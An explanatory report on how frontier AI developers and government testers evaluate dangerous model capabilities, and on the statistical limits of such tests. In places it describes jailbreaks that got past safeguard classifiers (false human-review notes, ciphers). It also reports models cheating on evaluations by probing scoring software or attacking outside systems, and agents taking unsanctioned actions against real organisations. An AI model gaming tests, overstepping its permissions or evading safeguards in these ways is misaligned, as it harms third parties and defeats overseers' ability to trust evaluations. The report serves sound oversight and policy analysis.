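The companies' lists of risks differ. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it restricts Fable's use in that field. OpenAI has one, and its hardest case, Astra, involved cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would handle such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Harmful manipulation then reappeared, along with loss of control, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published that document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

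The companies also make different kinds of promises about safeguards. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these requirements as stronger than before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure the company has to be that they work. The objection is strong, because a company that judges for itself whether it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk can release almost anything it sincerely believes to be safe. Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, at least lets a reviewer challenge the reasoning, though the reviewer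 works for the same company.

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, unless marginal risk played a major part. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

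Company leaders can also hold models back without citing a test result. Three weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

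For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher biology threshold. The threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that wants a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. The comparable threshold in its March 2025 policy concerned substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

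For the stand-in tasks, teams worked with the model on one of two scenarios, either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Neither is a weapon, but both presumably require some of the same skill in planning original work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another of the company's models. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours participants said would not have been enough.

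The baseline is uncertain, however, because it relies on the graders' estimates and the participants' opinions of their own limits, and people sometimes misjudge how they would have done without a tool they have just used. A control group without the model would have been better evidence.

The teams had saved a great deal of time, but the graders did not think the resulting plans were very workable, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. This bears directly on the threshold, since a world-leading specialist would supply that judgement.

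The teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. If so, the exercise did not show everything the model could do, and a better-equipped team might have done better.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, so it kept the biology protections for the lower threshold, put Fable 5.2 on general sale, and let verified organisations apply for Mythos 5.2. METR's outside evaluation for the system card (METR, 2026) covered the model's ability to do AI research, not biology.

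The opposite verdict might not have stopped the release. Under its plans, Anthropic would have extended its protections to more kinds of use, identified the most worrying routes to a new weapon and shared recommendations with policymakers. It recommends more for the whole industry, probably including security strong enough to stop most attacks by leading states' hackers.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He is right that this is a weakness. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, two reports scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility would count as crossing, readers could check that it hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the results.

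His other complaint is about sudden change. Each model does modestly better than the last, and the company can reasonably say that such a small improvement is unlikely to have made the difference. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic failures, and that there will be a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, acknowledges a similar problem. It lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

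The best reply is that Anthropic tests often. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out ten weeks apart, so if progress is smooth, the feasibility scores should rise visibly before they become alarming. Frequent testing helps less if capability jumps in a single model, and it doesn't help if the jump happens between releases. A user who found a better way to organise the model's work, or to check its ideas for originality, could make an already released model much more useful for this purpose, and no new launch would prompt Anthropic to repeat the exercise.

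## What do government testers and the EU AI Office do?

Anthropic itself decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher biology threshold. Governments oversee this kind of decision in several ways. Britain tests the models that companies agree to share. The United States has a classified hacking benchmark and invites companies to allow a review before release. The EU leaves most of the testing to developers but can fine them for doing it badly. California and New York rely on published plans and incident reports, and Chinese regulators focus mainly on what chatbots say to the public.

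### Britain tests by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot demand a model or delay a launch. Companies voluntarily give it access to unreleased models, and in return they get expertise that they would struggle to hire. AISI pointed out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that a state tester can draw on national-security information, which helps it assess how a real attacker would operate. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

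In 2024 the institute tested four things: whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; their effects on people and society, such as manipulation; their ability to act for long periods without supervision; and the strength of their safeguards. It has since added tests of how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2026 study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and another in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. British testers therefore look at propensity as well as capability, although most company thresholds concern only capability.

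Launch dates leave little time for testing, so the institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two trying to draw out more of the model's abilities by hand. A big jump in capability leads to several weeks of full testing, with expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift trial. The institute admitted it did not know how often a quick test would miss something that a slow one would catch. It also thought the science was too young for an outside tester to certify that a model was safe.

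The AI Security Institute's hacking tests show what it can do with a few days of access to a model. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can practise an attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to take over. In spring 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The institute's older ranges had a weak path deliberately built in. For its next one, Zero Energy, it spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a network without one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

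GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range on all 12 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

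The AI Security Institute ran these tests on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 with the cyber safeguards off, so the results do not reflect what the public can get from the model (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The tests did not decide the release. OpenAI itself rated the model Critical for cyber capability when it launched it in mid-November, and the institute reported on December 1 that its results supported that rating. This gave outsiders a reason to believe a developer's alarming statement about its own product, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences straight away.

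Safeguard testing has changed products more directly. The best-documented cases date from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the British and American testers. Anthropic had let the testers attack early versions of the classifiers that block weapons questions. They got through with methods such as adding false notes that a human had already reviewed the request, or disguising the request with a cipher. Anthropic fixed those weaknesses. One jailbreak worked on so many kinds of question that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering fixes.

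The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But the testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they had tried. Their fixes make attacks harder but not impossible, and a company can still release a model with vulnerabilities that the testers reported, since nothing obliges it to act on them.

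Testing has also become riskier for the testers. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. One of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

### The American request to go first

UK AISI tests models by invitation, so developers can exclude it. On September 9, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models for the first time. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the reason was a White House request that both companies not share new models with the British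 until the US government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable worry if a model can find unknown holes in government software, since every additional team with access is another place from which it might leak. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But if Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the British had missed, the policy can't have delayed their access to earlier ones for long.

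On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account, in which the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. Better evidence came a month later, when the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release. This shows that OpenAI has resumed sharing, but not that Anthropic has, and the dispute began with an Anthropic model.

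For about a month, the most experienced government testing team saw less because of a request from another country's cybersecurity office. Nobody broke a law or a publicly known contract. Britain could give its institute a legal right to test models sold in Britain, but that might not help with a model that an American company is not yet selling anywhere.

### The United States: a secret benchmark and a voluntary review

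CAISI, the American counterpart, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American closed models at hacking. Like UK AISI, CAISI can test the models it is given and report its findings to the developer, but it cannot block a release.

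The Commerce Department hired a director for the US testing centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, adds that three senior officials were to move there altogether. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Either may turn out to be right, but the halt in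 publishing already does harm, because the public can't use unpublished tests to check a developer's claims, which was the main use of the British test in December.

Much of the responsibility has shifted to a newer arrangement under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with others, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the NSA, which breaks codes and protects classified networks, administers the benchmarks.

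A participating developer would submit its model for the classified test. If the model scores above the secret threshold, the government would ask for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. During that time, officials can look for weaknesses in the government's own systems and help defenders prepare. The developer may then release the model whatever the officials have found. An unsigned draft would have allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

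The administration more or less met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the framework was ready, but the official who confirmed it gave no details of its contents. The next day, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the assessments cover offensive hacking. They would presumably not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses, although CAISI's own work includes biology.

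Mingyan (Iris) Liu of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticizes this design because the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, with the cleared agencies still making the final decision. She also wants public criteria for trusted partners, because a company the government rejects currently has no standard to appeal to.

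Secrecy has benefits, because attackers could learn from a public hacking benchmark and developers could train their models on it. Liu's proposal doesn't require anyone to publish the tests, only to let a second team with security clearance check them, and it is hard to see how that would reduce those benefits. The proposal's weak point is the independence of the assessors. The research centres she names take no money from AI developers, so they avoid the conflict of interest that worries her most, but they depend on contracts from the same agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

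### When Washington did stop a model

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied anywhere in the world, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and switched off both models for everyone.

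The letter came after another American company warned that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could reach their unrestricted hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models were already in use. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it ended the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

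The American government can stop a model in practice, at least temporarily, but it is less clear whether it can do so lawfully. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software over the internet without receiving the code was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown considers the worldwide reach of the licence requirement unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government had not published the letter when it took effect, so outsiders could not compare it with a stated rule.

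It also fit poorly with the shared model of oversight. A report of a broken safeguard, from a rival company's researchers or people they knew of, triggered it after release. It involved no capability threshold and no publicly known government test. On the same day as the first exemption, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of trusted partners first because the government had asked. After seeing a competitor lose its best product for 18 days, a company may not regard such a request as entirely voluntary. The requests have since multiplied. In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, and by then several companies had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

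### The EU: developers test, and the Office can check

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find flaws. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

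The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns those few lines into a procedure. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and prove its compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories write a safety framework, much like the ones the companies already had, and apply it to each model. They must examine four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They run lighter tests at set points during training and a full assessment before release. By the day the model goes on the market, they must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and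 complete it within 15 business days.

The Code goes beyond capability testing in four places, and its wording in each decides how far.

The Code requires signatories to consider a model's propensities, including tendencies to deceive people, resist being told to stop, and work with other AI systems towards a harmful end. For testing, however, it lists capabilities, propensities, the tools and settings available to the model, "and/or" the model's effects. A developer could satisfy that sentence with capability tests alone, unless the risk obviously depends on behaviour, as loss of control does.

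Signatories to the Code must also use independent testers alongside their own, and give them enough time, computing power and access. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1 and far longer than UK AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a developer may skip outside testing if it can show that its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The second exemption could matter a good deal, since few organisations can do this work.

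Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days if a signatory's model is involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Capability tests cannot supply this information because it concerns events that have already happened.

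Last, developers have to monitor their models after release by collecting evidence from users, bug reports and their own observation. They also have to give independent researchers free access to the most capable version they have on the market, including versions with fewer safeguards. For its most capable models, a signatory must update its report to the AI Office at least every six months.

All of this informs the release decision, which still rests on the Code's capability-based risk tiers. A developer that found worrying behaviour in a model below its top tier would have to take the finding into account, but the Code does not set a level of bad behaviour at which the developer must delay release.

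Since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act on a bad report. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through the programming interface or to the source code. It can order the developer to add safeguards, and it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines run to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Office to a model it thinks is dangerous.

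Developers do not need the Office's approval to launch a model, so even a prompt recall would come after the public had used it. Inquiries also begin with private requests for documents, and four months is a short time for one to finish, so the number of public fines or recalls would be a poor measure of how actively the Office is enforcing the rules. In the meantime, its strongest tool may be the report, because a company that must explain a decision to a regulator that can fine it has a reason to write the explanation carefully.

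### California and New York: publish, report, and don't mislead

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow frameworks that explain how they set capability thresholds, test against them, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their model weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments.

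The legislature defined the risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The causes it had in mind include a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human control, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Two parts of SB 53 cover situations that most capability tests don't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and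 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law does not let California test a model or block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report dangers. What the state can enforce therefore depends largely on what the companies promised. A developer that breaks its own strict framework is in more legal trouble than one that follows a vague framework. The main weakness of enforcing companies' own words is that it gives their lawyers a reason to make the documents vaguer.

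New York's RAISE Act is much like California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

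Both laws face some risk from the federal government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft of a bill from June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily pre-empted certain state AI laws, but a discussion draft has no legal force. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, following an earlier presidential order on national AI policy. Colorado's law addresses unfair decisions rather than catastrophes, so the case is a weak guide to how SB 53 would fare in court.

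### China checks what the model will say

In China, a company needs clearance before it launches a chatbot for the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI of August 2023, any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before it opens. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

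The assessment is mainly about content. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as by inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Other risks concern discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and accuracy. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws 1,000 or more at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 5 percent limit checks that the model has not simply learned to refuse everything.

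Chinese testers measure a model's behaviour against numerical pass marks and can block the model, a combination no Western regime offers. But the tests mostly cover what the model says, so a model that answered every political question correctly could pass even if it were very good at hacking. Chinese officials know about the other dangers. A governance framework published with the regulator's backing in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge, but it is guidance, not a condition of registration.

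### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it examines | When | Access to the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy, safeguards, alignment | Before and after release | Voluntary, sometimes with safeguards off | Nobody |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary | Nobody under the order; Commerce used export controls against two released models in June 2026 |
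| CAISSI | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer's tests of capabilities and, less strictly, propensities; outside evaluations; incidents; monitoring | During development, at release and afterwards | Compulsory if the Commission requires it | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
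| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, release reports, incidents, internal use | At release, after incidents and usually every three months | None | Nobody; fines only |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incidents | From January 1, 2027 | None | Nobody; fines only |
| China's security assessment | Political and other content, refusals | Before public launch | Compulsory | The Cyberspace Administration |

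## How much can a capability test prove?

Most of these regimes depend at some point on a tester concluding that a model cannot do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that a model can't break into a network than to show that it can, because one successful break-in is enough to show that it can.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success on a task sets a lower bound on its ability, but failure doesn't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out the best it could do.

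Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws in one attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

The argument is logically sound, but it applies to any claim that something won't happen, and people act on such claims every day. Engineers can often use a theory to decide how large a margin to leave. AI testers have no such theory, and Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require. Testers therefore have to argue from test results alone that a model lacks a capability, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

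### When a failed test is good evidence

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Testers who worry about criminals only need to know what a criminal could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. If the testers are better at elicitation than the criminals and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, the criminals probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such testing was possible in principle but that nobody's tests were good enough.

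Testers can have advantages over people who might misuse the model, such as a version that doesn't refuse, or permission to train it on the dangerous task. They lose most of these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. They are also more likely to outdo an amateur than an intelligence service. Even with these advantages, testers might not find every ability that a misaligned model could use when acting on its own.

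An inability argument works best when its author writes out every step. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) did this for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the easiest ways a model could help an attacker, such as raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice who can find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They then choose tasks to represent that skill, mainly capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. If the model can't bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's score, and the tests followed good practice, the developer can argue that the model doesn't create that risk.

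The template requires a developer to state assumptions that a test score alone would not show. One is that a model that fails the easy scenarios will also fail the hard ones. This is doubtful, because Bengio and colleagues describe current models as "jagged", doing well on some difficult tasks and badly on some simple ones. Goemans and colleagues also accept that testers may be unable to anticipate new kinds of attack, so the developer has to monitor the model after release and revise the argument if such attacks appear.

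An inability argument is reasonable when the model falls far short of the threshold, when testers have tried harder than likely attackers could, and when extra effort has stopped improving the results. The argument gets weaker as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments early on, but would eventually have to argue that safeguards contain abilities the models do have.

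### What 300 failures can rule out

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company from earlier, asks its model to break into a simulated network 300 times, and it fails every time. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the 95 percent upper bound at the value of p for which that chance falls to 5 percent:

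(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 attempts, the upper bound is 1 percent. The test can't distinguish a true rate of zero from one of, say, half a percent.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. At a success rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Tarn's clean result therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as Tarn's testers did.

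Low success rates matter more when a model has many users. If people send Tarn 3 a hundred million requests a month, and one in 10,000 is a serious attempt at this kind of break-in, that is 10,000 attempts a month. At a 1 percent success rate, 100 of them succeed. At a success rate of one in 10,000, about one succeeds each month, and a test of 300 attempts would have recorded no successes 97 percent of the time. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, Tarn would need three million attempts without a success.

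How worrying a low success rate is depends on whether the user can recognise success, so a 1 percent rate is more worrying in hacking than in biology. A hacker knows at once that a break-in has worked and can ignore the 99 failures before it. A novice trying to grow a pathogen may not know which of 100 answers is right, and checking each one could take weeks.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they rarely are. Tarn's 300 attempts might consist of ten tasks run 30 times each, with the same instructions and software. A faulty tool would spoil all 30 attempts at a task. If repeating a task gave no new information, Tarn would really have ten observations, and its upper bound would be 26 percent. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AISI, examined 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and tool failures among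 them. A score counts these as failures, but they don't show that the model lacks the ability.

Real attackers learn from one another, so their attempts aren't independent either. A trick that one person in 10,000 discovers can work for everyone who reads about it the next day.

Testing also has to resemble the real world, which makes it riskier. In a 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 runs, the AI Security Institute left the internet connected because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' underlying abilities. During the exercise, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but testers then learn less about what the model could do with internet access.

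### How late a warning can be

Developers test each new model, hoping to notice when one crosses a capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late developers might notice.

They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and suppose that tests exist for each level. A model's true level is y. Tests for levels above y always fail, so there are no false alarms. Tests at or below y sometimes succeed, at a rate r that Bova and colleagues call the test sensitivity. The testers report the highest level they detect. If r is constant, the chance that they detect nothing above some level x is

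exp(−r × (y − x))

If r varies, the exponent is the total sensitivity of the tests between x and y. A model can therefore go undetected either because it has only just crossed the threshold or because the tests above the threshold are weak.

In the basic example, the danger threshold is 5, and Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. If a model's true danger level is 7, the more sensitive tests miss that it has crossed the threshold about 2 percent of the time, and the less sensitive ones 37 percent. If each generation of models adds one unit of danger, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing half a generation late on average, and the less sensitive ones a generation and a half late. By the time models reach level 10, the less sensitive tests have still missed the crossing in about 8 percent of cases.

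Next, they suppose that the testers lacked the resources to build good tests above level 6, so sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The weaker tests miss the crossing about 40 percent of the time. Yet the average delay falls slightly, to 1.27 generations, because it counts only the crossings that the testers eventually notice. A company that reported its average delay would therefore look better with weaker tests. If the threshold lies above the level where good tests become scarce, both sets of tests miss more than 80 percent of crossings.

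Bova and colleagues also simulate competition, in which companies pay for good tests early on but spend less on new ones as the commercial rewards grow. The estimates stay accurate while the old tests still cover the current models. Once the models outgrow the tests, the estimates fall far behind just past the threshold. The years of accurate results could leave everyone overconfident. They recommend spreading a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, and they warn that making up for a late start costs more.

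They chose the numbers for illustration, and they say the sensitivity of real tests is difficult to estimate. Models' abilities are so uneven that danger probably doesn't lie on a single scale. The assumption of no false alarms also fits 2026 poorly, because models now sometimes pass tests by cheating.

### Scores that rise with the budget

The best recent evidence on missed abilities concerns how much computing a test allows. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to keep costs down. In March 2026, for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular raised the limits on some of their private hacking tasks. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly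 the same amount.

A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* presented a broader analysis. It estimated the longest hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, the models could complete tasks of about two hours, and with 50 million, about 14 hours. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, which takes a human expert around 20 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest and most worrying ones first.

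Newer models also gained more from a bigger budget than older ones did. For models released over the past year, progress looked about 60 percent faster at the bigger budget. A tester who kept the same budget each year would underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical results behind some of these findings. They ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size on the five sets outside hacking. Extra computing did not help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit.

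A score that stops rising as the budget grows is the nearest thing testers have to an upper bound, and it is much better evidence than a single score. But McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, and they warn that a flat curve may mean only that the set-up failed to bring out what the model could do. They also made five attempts at each task, which is enough to show the trend but too few to show much about a single task that a model never solved, because five failures rule out only success rates above about 45 percent.

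### When success doesn't count

Success on a test may not prove that a model can do the task, as Barnett and Thiergart thought it did, because the model may have cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how models tried to win hacking exercises by breaking the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the scoring software for the answer. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

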